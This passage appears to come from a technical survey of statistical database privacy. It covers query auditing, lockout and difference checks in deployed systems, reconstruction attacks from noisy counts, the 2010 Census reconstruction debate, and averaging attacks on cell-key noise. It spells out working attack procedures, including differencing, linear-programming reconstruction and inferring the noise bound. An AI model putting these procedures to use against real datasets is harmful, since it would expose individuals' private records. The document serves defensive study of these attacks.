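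Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed a probabilistic standard, under which the server allows an answer if it barely changes the probability that a person's value lies in any small range. This standard requires an assumption about what the user believed at the start, and users who know more than assumed may learn more than intended.

Another proposal, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, describes a server that still lets refusals reveal information, but works out everything a user could infer from each one and includes it in all later checks. The method handles sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics by solving a series of optimisation problems. The server would have to work out what a refusal would reveal before refusing, because in the salary example the refusal alone reveals *c*.

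### How many questions survive

Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an audited server that returns exact sums can keep answering queries with few refusals if its database is large.

With *n* records, the server can give at most *n* − 1 answers that users could not have computed from earlier ones, because *n* independent linear equations would determine every value. This limit is high for a large database, but the server may reach its terminal state sooner. In the eight-person firm, it did so after three answers rather than seven, because users could select records only by department and sex.

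If every combination of the permitted attributes described at least two people, the server would never have to refuse a query, since no set of queries could separate those people. Refusals are needed only because some people are unique on the attributes in the query. Large databases have fewer such people when the attributes are broad, but a server that lets users filter by exact age, occupation and district will have many.

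The finding is encouraging for exact sums, but it relies on the most lenient standard. Under that standard, the server may give answers that raise the estimated probability that someone has a condition to 80%, or that confine a salary to a narrow range. A server that also withheld those answers would have to refuse more often.

### Colluding users and exhausted answers

An auditing server has to pool its users' histories, since colluders could otherwise split a differencing attack between them. But with a pooled history, a few early questions can block many later ones. Suppose the first user of the firm's server asks about men in Legal, women in Sales and men in Sales. The row-space test allows all three questions. From then on, the server must refuse every question that includes the woman in Legal, because the user could subtract the other groups' totals to find her value. This means nobody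 can learn the total for the firm, for Legal or for women. The first user may have blocked these totals deliberately or by accident.

Gomatam and colleagues call this a problem of user equity and consider it a matter of policy. Clearing the server's history every year would not solve it, since users keep the old answers.

An agency can avoid the race by deciding in advance which queries to answer. *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise* recommends using Audit Expert statically, in this way. Auditing live queries was considered practical only for small databases, but the static version needs much less time and storage and can also handle large ones. However, the agency has to guess which queries researchers will want to run.

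### What users already know

Even a pooled history contains only the answers this server has given. If the first query is about the two men in Sales, the row-space test lets the server answer it, although either man can then work out the other's bit from the answer and his own bit.

The server could allow for this by adding the unit vector for a user's own record to that user's history. It would then refuse the question when either man asked it. However, a man in Sales could get a colleague in Legal to ask for him. To be safe against anyone who knows one person's value, the server must refuse whenever the row space contains a combination involving only two people. If users may know ℓ values, it must refuse combinations of ℓ + 1 people or fewer. The agency cannot find out what ℓ is, and the number of combinations to check grows rapidly with ℓ.

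Other publications create the same difficulty. The server could add the agency's own printed tables to the matrix as extra rows, but it cannot add tables it does not have, such as those in a hospital's annual report.

### Records that change

Audit Expert can easily deal with newcomers. The server gives a ninth employee a new column, with zeros in all the old rows. If someone asked for the firm's total before the hire and asks again afterwards, the new row minus the old one is the newcomer's unit vector, so the server refuses. Unfortunately, hiring one person then makes the firm's current total unavailable.

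Departures are harder to handle, because deleting a person's column can reveal their data. Suppose the server has said that two people in Legal have the condition, and the woman in Legal leaves the firm. If the server deletes her column, the old Legal row covers only the two men. A new question about Legal covers the same two men, so the server treats it as a repeat and answers 1. The user subtracts this from the earlier 2 and learns that the woman who left has the condition.

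Deleting columns can also cause false alarms. Suppose the server has answered a question about the two men in Sales, and one of them leaves. Deleting his column reduces the old row to a unit vector for the other man. The server then treats the remaining man's bit as known, although the user knows only the total for both men.

The server therefore has to keep columns for people who have left, and a small database with high turnover can end up with a very large matrix. Chin restricted the scheme to databases that do not change. Shieh and Lin found that the server can safely delete a column if every column linked to it through answered queries also belongs to someone who has left. They also shrank the matrix by giving one column to each group of people who have always appeared in queries together. In the eight-person firm, this replaces eight columns with four.

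The deletion rule helps most when queries cover separate groups of people. If the matrix contains a row for the whole firm, that row links everyone, and the server cannot delete anybody's column until all eight people have left.

### Rules in working systems

The deployed checks closest to auditing are simpler than those in these papers. Hospitals use the program i2b2 to let researchers count the patients who meet a condition. According to i2b2's *Setfinder Query* documentation, by default a user who may see only totals can run the same query seven times within 30 days before the program locks the account, and only an administrator can unlock it. A hospital can change these numbers, or turn the lockout off by setting the query limit to −1. The program also adds random error to the patient counts, and by default returns zero if the true count is three or less.

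This rule is meant to stop users from repeating a query, which could let them average out the random error. It would not stop someone from asking once about Legal and once about men in Legal, since those are different queries.

SHRINE, which sends a researcher's query to several hospitals at once, instead locked out users who ran too many queries with the same non-zero result. According to Harvard Catalyst's *net.shrine.adapter.AdapterLockout*, the software treated this pattern as a possible attempt to identify one patient. Once a user passed the threshold, the hospital's system rejected all of that user's queries. A researcher who kept rewording a query without changing which patients it matched could trigger the lockout by accident, and administrators had to find out what the user had intended. A differencing attack could avoid the lockout, because its two totals differ whenever the target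 has the condition. The documentation advises most networks to turn the feature off from version 1.22.8 and lists it as retired in version 1.26.

SHRINE still perturbs its counts. *Estimating the incidence and risk factors of postpartum hemorrhage*, a 2026 medical study, reports that the system adds or subtracts up to 10 patients and then rounds to the nearest five, so repeating a query can return a different count.

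Google's Ads Data Hub comes closer to a real audit. It lets advertisers analyse records of who saw or clicked on their advertisements, but returns only totals. In June 2026, Google's *Privacy checks* page listed a minimum of 50 users for most rows of a result, or 10 if the query uses only clicks and conversions. The system also limits how many times an advertiser can access the same piece of data, and compares each new result with the advertiser's previous ones.

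In an example on Google's *Difference checks* page, one job reports 400 users for a campaign, and a later job would report 401 for the same campaign. The system removes the campaign's row from the second result because the two counts differ by a single user. If the total across all rows is too close to an earlier total, the system removes the entire result. It compares the users as well as the totals, so two groups of the same size can both appear if they contain different people.

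These checks also affect honest advertisers. The underlying data change during the day, so a query that worked in the morning can lose rows in the afternoon. Each repeat also adds to the history that the system checks later results against. Google advises advertisers not to run several queries that end on the current day, and to vary their dates or campaigns. The system can add up the removed rows and show them as one row if the combined row passes the checks. For example, rows of 45 and 6 users become one row of 51.

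These comparisons should catch most simple differencing attacks and many trackers. But if the system compares results only in pairs, it could miss a combination like the one in the eight-person firm, where the danger came from four answers together. Its decisions also depend on which users are in the hidden data, so they are not simulatable. Suppose an advertiser saw 400 users for a campaign, then widened the query slightly and found the row missing from the results. The advertiser could infer that the change had added few people or none, which is less revealing than an exact value but still gives information about a small group.

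Google's *Ads Data Hub Policies* also forbid customers by contract to break totals down into individuals or identify anyone, and customers who do may lose access. In the version of Ads Data Hub for marketers, customers can choose random noise instead of difference checks, and Google then lowers the minimum number of users per row.

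## Reconstructing a whole hidden column from noisy counts

An auditing server returns exact answers or none. Output perturbation, the other main defence, answers every query but adds a random error. An error of a few people hardly matters in a study of thousands, but it hides the one-person difference that a subtraction attack relies on. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors have to be. If they are too small, an attacker can combine many answers and solve for nearly the whole hidden column. This is called a reconstruction attack.

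Their model generalises the eight-person firm to *n* secret bits. A query names a set of people, and the server returns the count of ones among them with an error of at most *E*, which it may choose by any method. The attacker knows *E* and who is in the database, but none of the bits.

### Asking about every subset

Suppose first that the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible sets of people. The attacker then searches for a column of zeros and ones whose counts are all within *E* of the server's answers, and outputs any such column. At least one exists, because the true column meets this condition. Dinur and Nissim proved that any column that meets it differs from the true column in at most 4*E* places.

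For the proof, let *A* be the people whose true bit is 1 but whose bit in the attacker's column is 0, and let *B* be the people whose true bit is 0 but whose bit in the attacker's column is 1.

1. One of the queries asked about exactly the people in *A*. The true count is |*A*|, and the count in the attacker's column is 0. The server's answer is within *E* of both, so |*A*| is at most 2*E*.
2. Another query asked about exactly the people in *B*. Here the true count is 0 and the attacker's column gives |*B*|, so |*B*| is also at most 2*E*.
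3. The attacker's column is wrong only for people in *A* or *B*, so it has at most 4*E* mistakes.

The attacker never learns which queries these were, and does not need to, having asked them all.

With 100 people and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 80 bits right. However, the attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ queries, which is more than 10³⁰, and a script sending a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

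No attacker could guarantee far fewer than 4*E* wrong bits. A server can pick 2*E* people and count half of those included in any query as having the condition. This never changes an answer by more than *E* and reveals nothing about those 2*E* bits, so in the worst case the attacker gets at least *E* of them wrong. *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (Moran and Nesterova, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for attackers who ask how far a guess is from the hidden object. It shows that counting queries are essentially equivalent to asking how many entries in a guessed column are wrong. If each such distance may be off by δ, the best guaranteed error is usually between δ and 2δ, even with unlimited queries.

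The huge number of queries is also hard to avoid when the errors are a fixed percentage of *n*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes a server that secretly draws a random half of the records, computes every answer from that half, and doubles it. The other half of the bits never affect any answer, so an attacker can only guess them. If the bits are like coin tosses, the attacker will get at most about 75% of all the bits right. Yet the server can keep every error within 5% of *n* while answering a number of queries that grows exponentially with *n*. *Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) shows a similar limit when the hidden values can be any real numbers. To get close to the best possible accuracy, the attacker needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of hidden values.

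### A feasible number of random subsets

An attacker who faces smaller errors can manage with far fewer queries. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack has three steps:

1. The attacker asks about random sets of people, including each person with probability one half. Dinur and Nissim used about *n* log² *n* such queries, and later analyses reduced this to a fixed multiple of *n*.
2. The attacker looks for numbers *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, each between 0 and 1, that reproduce every answer to within *E*. Allowing fractions turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.
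3. The attacker rounds each *c*ᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1.

To see why this works, suppose that *k* of the rounded bits are wrong. Each of those *c*ᵢ was then at least one half away from the true bit. A random query includes each person with probability one half. The included differences partly cancel, but the total over the query still typically differs from the true total by about √*k*/4 or more. This is because the standard deviation is half the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and that sum is at least *k*/4. A column that passes the attacker's test can differ from the truth by at most 2*E* on any query. If √*k* is many times larger than *E*, each random query therefore has a good chance of ruling out the bad column. With enough queries, the chance that any bad column passes them all becomes tiny, even though there are exponentially many candidates.

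The number of mistakes is therefore at most a constant times *E*². If *E* is much smaller than √*n*, this is a small fraction of *n*, and the attacker recovers almost everyone's bit. Later papers call such a server "blatantly non-private". If *E* is about √*n* or more, the argument gives no useful bound. Even a column of coin tosses, which is wrong for about half the people, produces counts that typically differ from the true counts by only about √*n*, so errors of that size can hide the difference between the two columns.

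For a million people, √*n* is 1,000. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) argue in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* that agencies can often accept errors of this size, since many queries on such a database cover several hundred thousand people. This is reasonable for large totals, but an attacker can also treat a subgroup as a separate database. In a village of 400 people, the threshold is about 20, and a random half of the village has only 200 people. Errors that would protect the village are therefore about 10% of the size of the query set, so they distort studies of small areas much more than they distort large totals.

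### Errors that stop a limited attacker

Dinur and Nissim also proved that errors of about √*T*, times a factor that grows slowly with *n*, are enough to protect the data against an attacker who can take at most *T* steps, and so can ask at most *T* queries. For each query, their server tosses somewhat more than *T* coins, subtracts the expected number of heads from the actual number, and adds the difference to the true answer.

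This noise protects people even if the attacker finishes querying, picks a target, and then learns everyone else's bit. The attacker can subtract the known bits from each answer, which leaves up to *T* noisy readings of the target's bit. Averaging *T* independent readings divides their typical error by √*T*, but that error starts out somewhat larger than √*T*, so the average is still too imprecise to tell 0 from 1.

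A server that holds data on a million people and will only answer 10,000 queries could therefore use errors in the low hundreds rather than the thousands. But the result assumes that, before any queries, the bits look like independent coin tosses to the attacker. This assumption fails if the attacker knows, for example, that a condition runs in families. The limit *T* also has to cover the queries of everyone who might pool their answers, for as long as the data stay sensitive. Differential privacy later removed the assumption about what the attacker knows, and it sets the noise using a single budget for all the answers.

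Errors large enough to prevent reconstruction do not necessarily protect everyone. A server that answers from a random half of its records prevents recovery of the whole column, but it may expose every person in the half it uses. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) describes a case in which adding noise to published averages prevents reconstruction. But in that case, preventing an attacker from telling whether a given person is in the data (membership inference) would require more records as the number of attributes grows.

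However, membership inference can sometimes lead to reconstruction. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, consider an attacker who lists candidate records, from which a model's training data are then chosen at random. For *n* training records, the list needs only somewhat more than *n*² candidates. The attacker tests each candidate for membership and keeps those that pass. If false alarms are rare enough, every record kept is training data. This attacker has far more control over the data than a user of a statistical server, so the result does not contradict the 2025 example.

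### When some answers are wildly wrong

The three-step attack assumes that every answer is within *E* of the true count. One very inaccurate answer could leave the linear program with no solution, so a server's operator might try to protect the data by returning mostly accurate answers and an occasional useless one.

*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that this fails. The attacker looks for the column whose answers to the queries have the smallest total absolute difference from the server's answers. Engineers use the same method, called linear-program decoding, to recover a message when part of the transmission is corrupted. In the main version of the attack, each query requests the sum of everyone's bits, with each bit multiplied by a random weight drawn from a normal distribution.

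The attacker recovers all but a constant times α² of the bits, as long as fewer than about 23.9% of the server's answers are arbitrarily wrong and the rest are within α of the true counts. The attack needs a fixed multiple of *n* queries.

The figure of 23.9% comes from comparing the true column with a wrong one. If the uncorrupted answers are exact, the true column fits them perfectly, and the wrong column is off by the difference between the two. On the corrupted queries, the server can at best make the wrong column fit perfectly, which leaves the true column off by that difference. The method can therefore choose the wrong column only if the corrupted queries carry at least half of the total difference between the two columns. These differences are normally distributed, and the largest 23.9% of normally distributed numbers, ignoring signs, add up to half of the total. If the server corrupts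 more than that share of the answers, it can make the method output any column it chooses.

The number of queries needed rises steeply as the share of corrupt answers nears the limit. The proof's constants imply about 2,300 queries per record if a tenth of the answers are corrupt, and over 100,000 if a fifth are. These are upper bounds, and a real attack may need far fewer.

A server defends best by corrupting the answers that matter most, and which answers those are depends on the attacker's queries. If the server chooses which answers to corrupt without looking at the queries, the reconstruction method still works when up to almost half of them are corrupted. If the large errors are also random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the method works even when almost every answer has one, as long as a small share of answers are accurate. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a server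 adding independent, symmetric noise must give almost every answer an error of about √*n* to prevent reconstruction.

They also describe an attack that works whenever slightly more than half of the answers are accurate, but it takes impractically long. No attack can identify a single column when only half of the answers are accurate, because a server could answer half of the queries from the true column and half from a copy with every bit flipped, and the attacker could not tell which half was which. When half or fewer of the answers are accurate, the attacker can still produce a short list of columns, one of which is close to the true column.

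Researchers still use the 2007 result to prove limits on accuracy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) applies it to algorithms that count distinct items in changing data. The result is useful there because the paper requires answers to be accurate only individually, so some answers in a long sequence may be wrong.

### Choosing the queries instead of drawing them at random

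Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random subsets with a fixed pattern of *n* queries. The attacker no longer has to solve a linear program, and an unlucky choice of queries can no longer make the attack fail. The number of computing steps falls from around *n*⁵ or more to around *n* log *n*. For a million records, it falls from at least 10³⁰ to about 20 million.

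The pattern for eight people is small enough to work through. Suppose the firm's server lets users choose any rows, and it changes three of the eight answers by one:

| Rows in the query | True count | Server's answer | Twice the answer, minus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4 | 4 | – |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
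| 1, 3, 6, 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 6, 7 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The last column estimates how many more ones are inside the query set than outside it, using the server's total of 4. To estimate the bit for a particular row, the attacker starts with the total, adds each number in the last column if the row is in that query, subtracts it if the row is not, and divides by 8. Row 1 is in every query, so its estimate is (4 + 4 + 2 − 2 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Row 4 gives (4 − 4 − 2 − 2 − 2)/8 = −0.75. The estimates for all eight rows are

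0.75, 0.25, 0.75, −0.75, 1.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25.

Rounding each value below one half to 0 and every other value to 1 gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is the secret column.

The method works because any two rows are on the same side of exactly four of the eight queries, counting the query about everyone, and on opposite sides of the other four. When the attacker estimates one row, the contributions of all the other rows cancel out. (Readers who know signal processing will recognise a Fourier transform.)

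An error of one is large for a database this small, and the result depends on which answers contain errors. If the server had left the final answer at 2 and instead reported 3 for rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, the attacker would have got rows 3 and 6 wrong.

For larger databases, the size of the noise limits how many bits the attacker can get wrong. If every answer is within *E* of the true count, each number in the last column is off by at most 3*E*, since it combines a doubled answer with the total. The squared errors in the *n* final estimates then add up to at most 9*E*². A wrong bit requires an error of at least one half, which adds at least a quarter to that sum, so the attacker makes at most 36*E*² mistakes. With a million people and errors of up to 50, at most 90,000 bits are wrong, so at least 91% are right. With errors of up to 1,000, the bound is 36 million mistakes, which is more than the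 number of people and so guarantees nothing.

Dwork and Yekhanin's other attack targets one person at a time. The number of queries it needs does not depend on the size of the database, whereas the previous attacks need about *n* queries before they reveal anything. The attacker chooses a prime *p* and sends queries that give each person a whole-number weight from 0 to *p* − 1.

Ideally, the attacker would give the target a weight of (*p* − 1)/2 and everyone else zero. The answer would be near 0 or near (*p* − 1)/2, depending on the bit. But the server might corrupt that particular answer, so the attacker never asks for it directly. Call its list of weights *q*. The attacker draws two random lists of weights, *u* and *v*, and sends the *p* − 1 queries

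*q* + *tu* + *t*²*v*, for *t* = 1, 2, …, *p* − 1,

keeping only the remainder after dividing each weight by *p*. If the answers are exact, their remainders follow a quadratic formula in *t*, and the value of that formula at *t* = 0 is the answer the attacker wanted. The attacker tries every possible quadratic and keeps one that closely matches more than half of the answers.

The paper's conditions allow, for example, a server that adds unlimited error to up to 40% of all possible answers and keeps the rest within 13 of the true values. The attacker can then use *p* = 2,003 and learn any chosen person's bit with at least 75% confidence from 2,002 queries. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote raises the confidence. However, the errors in the remaining answers must be much smaller than the largest weight, which Dwork and Yekhanin call the weakest aspect of their result.

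### What the attacker has to be able to ask

All these attacks require the server to accept queries about unusual sets of people. If users of the eight-person firm's server can filter only by department and sex, they cannot ask about the set of rows 1, 4, 6 and 7.

The attacker can select people by their attributes instead of by name. Cohen and colleagues describe each query as a rule that the server applies to everyone's known attributes. If each person has a different combination of attributes, an arbitrary enough rule can pick out almost any set of people. For example, a user might combine birth date and postcode into one number, scramble it with a function called a hash, and select everyone whose result is even. Dwork and colleagues note that the attacker can use hashes even before knowing enough to identify anyone. The attacker would recover a list of hash values with a secret bit next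 to each, and could look up a person's bit after learning their details.

Ordinary queries can also be varied enough for an attacker to reconstruct the column. Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, suffice. But a server can give strong protection with errors well below √*n* if users can ask only for a histogram or for how many people are above a threshold. Whether the theorem applies to a real server therefore depends on its query language. Researchers had to find suitable queries before they could attack Diffix, a commercial system.

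The attacker also needs roughly *n* informative answers or more to reconstruct a column of *n* unrelated bits, so a server that answers a few hundred questions about a million people is not at risk of exposing the whole column. The statistics in an agency's published tables count as answers too. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 Census, for a population of about 309 million.

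### Whether many databases fit the same answers

The Census Bureau cited the risk of reconstruction as a reason for protecting the 2020 Census with differential privacy, and critics have disputed both the theory and the evidence. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer point out that Dinur and Nissim assumed that the server computes true answers and then adds bounded errors. If an agency instead altered the records once and answered every query from the altered copy, an attacker could reconstruct only that copy.

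Answering from an altered copy of the column does not escape the limit on accuracy, because the copy is itself a column that fits all the answers. If the errors in its counts on random subsets are much smaller than √*n*, the theorem implies that it agrees with the true column almost everywhere, so recovering it is nearly as bad as recovering the true column. Dwork and colleagues had already warned that no "noisy table" can give very accurate answers to too many questions. Altering the records helps if the agency alters enough of them. For example, if each respondent misreports their bit with a known probability, the errors in the totals are about √*n*.

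The critics' other main objection is that many different databases may produce the same published statistics. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) argues that the census tables allow a practically infinite number of reconstructions, of which the Bureau used only one, and that each would assign different identities to the records.

Protection depends on how much the possible databases differ from each other, so their number is a poor measure of it. Dinur and Nissim never claimed that only one column fits. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, a vast number of columns may fit a full set of answers, but every one is at least 96% correct.

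In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 published sets of tables to reconstruct each resident's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The tables fix the number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block, so only race, ethnicity and exact age within a band can be uncertain. For each block, they calculated the largest share of records that could differ between two reconstructions, ignoring differences in exact age within a band.

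In 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fits the tables. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ between sets that fit. An attacker can do the same calculation from public data and so learn which blocks have only one solution. Adding tables helps the attacker, as the share of blocks with a unique solution was 65% with two fewer sets of tables.

One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show that four were White and twelve were Black, that nobody was Hispanic, and that one White resident was a man aged 67 to 69. He was the only man in the block in that age band, so anyone who knows his address and age can learn his recorded race and ethnicity from the tables.

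These results refute the claim that the tables leave the records largely undetermined, although the blocks with a unique solution tend to be small. Together they contain 97 million people, fewer than a third of the population. The attack only partly tests Dinur and Nissim's theorem, because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables but added no errors to the tables themselves. The attacker is therefore solving exact equations about small groups, as in the earlier example of the nine political donors. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that publishing exact counts for very small areas matters more than the choice of protection method, and the Alabama example supports them on this point.

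If several reconstructions fit the counts, an attacker can still rank the records by how likely they are to be right. The blog *Ted is writing things* explains that the attacker can run the reconstruction many times and count how often each record appears. A record that appears in every result is much more likely to be right than one that appears in a tenth of them. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) disputes that this ranking threatens respondents' privacy.

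### From a reconstructed record to a named person

Critics also object that a reconstructed record has no name on it. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) distinguishes the share of records an attacker reconstructs correctly from the share of those the attacker can match to the right person. Many people are at risk only if both shares are high.

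This objection doesn't apply to Dinur and Nissim's model, because the attacker already knows which row belongs to whom. Recovering the secret bit immediately reveals a named person's condition. The objection does apply to census tables, where the attacker needs another file with names, addresses, sexes and ages.

High accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose 30 people out of 1,000 have a condition and the server's errors are at most 10. The attack guarantees at most 40 mistakes, but an attacker who guessed that nobody had the condition would make only 30. Similarly, anyone can guess most people's race correctly in a block where nearly everyone is White.

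Abowd and colleagues addressed this by looking at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block, so that a guess based on the neighbours would be wrong. In the blocks with perfect reconstruction, they found 3.4 million such people who were also unique in their block on the characteristics used for matching. An attacker could infer these people's actual census responses with 95% accuracy, so the swapping had not protected them. They are about 1% of the population, far fewer than the 179 million re-identifications that Muralidhar had challenged, but this result is much stronger evidence of harm.

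Muralidhar had also argued that the Bureau could not confirm any re-identification without first showing that the reconstruction was unique, or at least that most reconstructions would link the same people to the same records. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) replies that if this uncertainty obstructed an attacker, it would already have lowered the measured success rate. It adds that Muralidhar studied an unrepresentative block and used the wrong version of the census categories.

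Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, repeats the argument that many databases can fit the same statistics, and extends the criticism to attacks that try to recover a model's training data. He argues that an attacker without the original data has no objective way to tell whether a reconstructed item is genuine. For the census tables, however, an attacker can use public data to prove that only one set of records fits. Attackers who extract text or images from a trained model usually have no equivalent proof.

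## Adding noise to answers, and averaging it away

Reconstruction combines answers to many different questions to recover a whole column. An attacker who wants only one count can sometimes just ask for it many times and average the answers.

Suppose the eight-person firm's server adds an error of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 to each answer, all equally likely, and draws a fresh error every time. The true number of people in Legal with the condition is 2. A single answer is right one time in five. The average of 25 answers has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.28 and rounds to the right number about 92% of the time. With 100 answers, the typical error falls to 0.14 and the average rounds correctly more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker can estimate the number for the men in Legal the same way, subtract it from the total, and learn whether the only woman there has the condition.

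Larger errors only delay this. An attacker needs 100 times as many queries to remove errors that are ten times as large.

### Giving the same people the same error

The server can counter averaging by returning the same noisy answer whenever a query recurs, which computer scientists call sticky noise. If the noise depends only on the query's wording, users can reword the query to get fresh noise. In the firm, for example, "people in Legal" and "people who are not in Sales" are the same three people. The Australian Bureau of Statistics therefore makes the noise in TableBuilder depend on which people are counted. Bailie and Chien call this principle "same contributors, same perturbation" in *ABS Perturbation Methodology Through the Lens of Differential Privacy*. TableBuilder also keeps its errors within a fixed range and replaces very small counts with zero.

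The server could follow this principle by storing the error it used for every set of people, but the list would soon become enormous. The cell-key method avoids storing anything. The UK's Office for National Statistics, which used the method for the 2021 Census, describes the steps:

1. The agency gives every record a random number, its record key.
2. When a user requests a table, the server adds up the record keys of the people in each cell. The result is the cell key.
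3. The server looks up the cell's true count and its cell key in a fixed table of errors, and adds the error it finds there to the count.

For example, suppose the three people in Legal have record keys 17, 203 and 88, which add up to 308. If the table of errors has 256 columns, the server can divide by 256 and keep the remainder, 52. It then looks in the row for a count of 3 and the column for key 52. If the entry is +1, the server reports four people in Legal. It will report four to every user who asks about these three people, however they word the question. Colluding users therefore gain nothing by repeating each other's queries, and the server doesn't need the long query history that an auditor has to keep. (The Australian version combines the keys in a slightly different way, with the same effect.)

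The method also disrupts subtraction. The answers for "Legal" and "men in Legal" have separate errors because they cover different sets of people. If each error can be up to 2 in either direction, a true difference of 1 could appear as anything from −3 to 5.

According to Sadeghi and Chien (2023), in *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy*, the Bureau chooses the errors in the table using the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, among those with a mean of zero and a variance within a set limit. If errors can run from −*D* to *D*, the probability of an error *z* is proportional to *e*^(−γ*z*²), where γ depends on the variance limit. This is a bell curve cut off at both ends. If the limit is loose enough, every error in the range is equally likely.

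Sticky noise has its own weakness, because a user can sometimes tell from two answers whether the same people contributed to both. Asghar and Kaafar describe one such attack, which others had already documented. Suppose an attacker knows that ten of the eleven people in a department belong to a union, and wants to know whether the eleventh does too. The attacker asks how many people are in the department, then how many union members are in it. If the eleventh person is a member, both questions cover the same people, so the answers must match. Otherwise the two answers have separate errors. If each error is a whole number from −2 to 2, all equally likely, the answers will differ 84% of the time, and any difference proves that the eleventh person is not a member.

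### Different questions with the same total

Unlike that attack, one found by Asghar and Kaafar requires no detailed knowledge of the group. The attacker asks different questions whose true answers must add up to the same total, without ever repeating a query.

Suppose the attacker wants the number of people in their thirties in a district with four suburbs. There are seven ways to divide the suburbs into two groups. Four separate one suburb from the other three, and three put two suburbs in each group. In every division, the true counts for the two groups add up to the district's total. But the 14 groups contain different sets of people, so the server gives each count its own error. If the true total is 100, one division might return 41 and 58, and another 72 and 30. The sums, 99 and 102, are separate estimates of the total, and the attacker can average them.

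An attribute with *m* categories has 2^(*m*−1) − 1 such divisions, so 12 categories provide 2,047. If the errors are equally likely to be any whole number from −*r* to *r*, each has a variance of *r*(*r* + 1)/3. Each sum contains two errors, and the average over *k* divisions therefore has a variance of

2*r*(*r* + 1)/(3*k*).

With *r* = 2 and *k* = 200, this is 0.02, the same accuracy as averaging 100 fresh answers to one repeated question. The attacker sends 400 queries and gets the exact total with 99.96% probability.

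The same method can recover counts that the server has replaced with zero. The attacker finds the exact total for a set of well-populated categories, both with and without the small category, and subtracts one total from the other. This matters most when the hidden count is 1, because anyone who knows enough about the person counted can then recognise them in the table and look for their other attributes.

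Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on an interface built on TableBuilder's algorithm. The interface added errors of up to 2 and suppressed counts of four or fewer. For ethical reasons, they did not attack the real census data. Their first data set had 600,000 made-up records and a target column with 107 possible values. Of these, 56 had no records and another six had between one and four. With 400 queries per value, or about 43,000 for the whole column, the attack recovered all 107 counts exactly, including the six suppressed counts and the 56 real zeros. With only 100 queries per value, it still got more than 95% of the counts right.

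They also used 32,561 records from the 1994 US census and tried to recover the number of people of each age. This table shows the share of 111 ages that they counted exactly, averaged over 100 runs:

| Largest error | 100 queries per age | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

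These shares slightly overstate the attack's accuracy, because 38 of the ages had no people and the attackers changed any negative result to zero. The pattern still fits the formula. Raising the largest error from 2 to 5 makes the variance five times as large, so the attacker needs about five times as many queries for the same accuracy.

### Finding the size of the errors

The Bureau does not publish *r*, the largest error that TableBuilder can add, but Asghar and Kaafar showed that a user can work it out. For any group, the user requests the number of men, the number of women and the total, then adds the first two and subtracts the third. The true counts cancel, so the result is a combination of the three errors and must lie between −3*r* and 3*r*. The user does this for many groups, takes the largest result (ignoring signs), divides it by three and rounds up.

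This gives the right value of *r* if at least one group has a result beyond 3(*r* − 1) in either direction. Of the (2*r* + 1)³ possible combinations of three errors, exactly 20 do. With *m* groups, the probability of success is therefore

1 − (1 − 20/(2*r* + 1)³)^*m*.

For *r* = 5, an attacker using 200 groups succeeds just over 95% of the time. Each group takes one table request, since a single table can contain all three counts. For *r* = 10, the attacker needs about 1,000 groups to succeed roughly 90% of the time.

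The calculation above suggests that this limit is not very difficult to find. Bailie and Chien, who worked at the Bureau, say that finding it is very difficult when users can define their own tables, and they count its secrecy among TableBuilder's defences against reconstruction. The averaging attack works without the limit, as long as the errors average zero. Cameron (2023), in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints*, compared TableBuilder's totals with the sums of the cells beneath them and concluded that large counts have a typical error of about 2, without trying to attack the system. That is a variance of 4, twice the variance in Asghar and Kaafar's main simulation, so the attack would need about twice as many queries to be equally accurate on the real system.

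### Proposed fixes and the Bureau's reply

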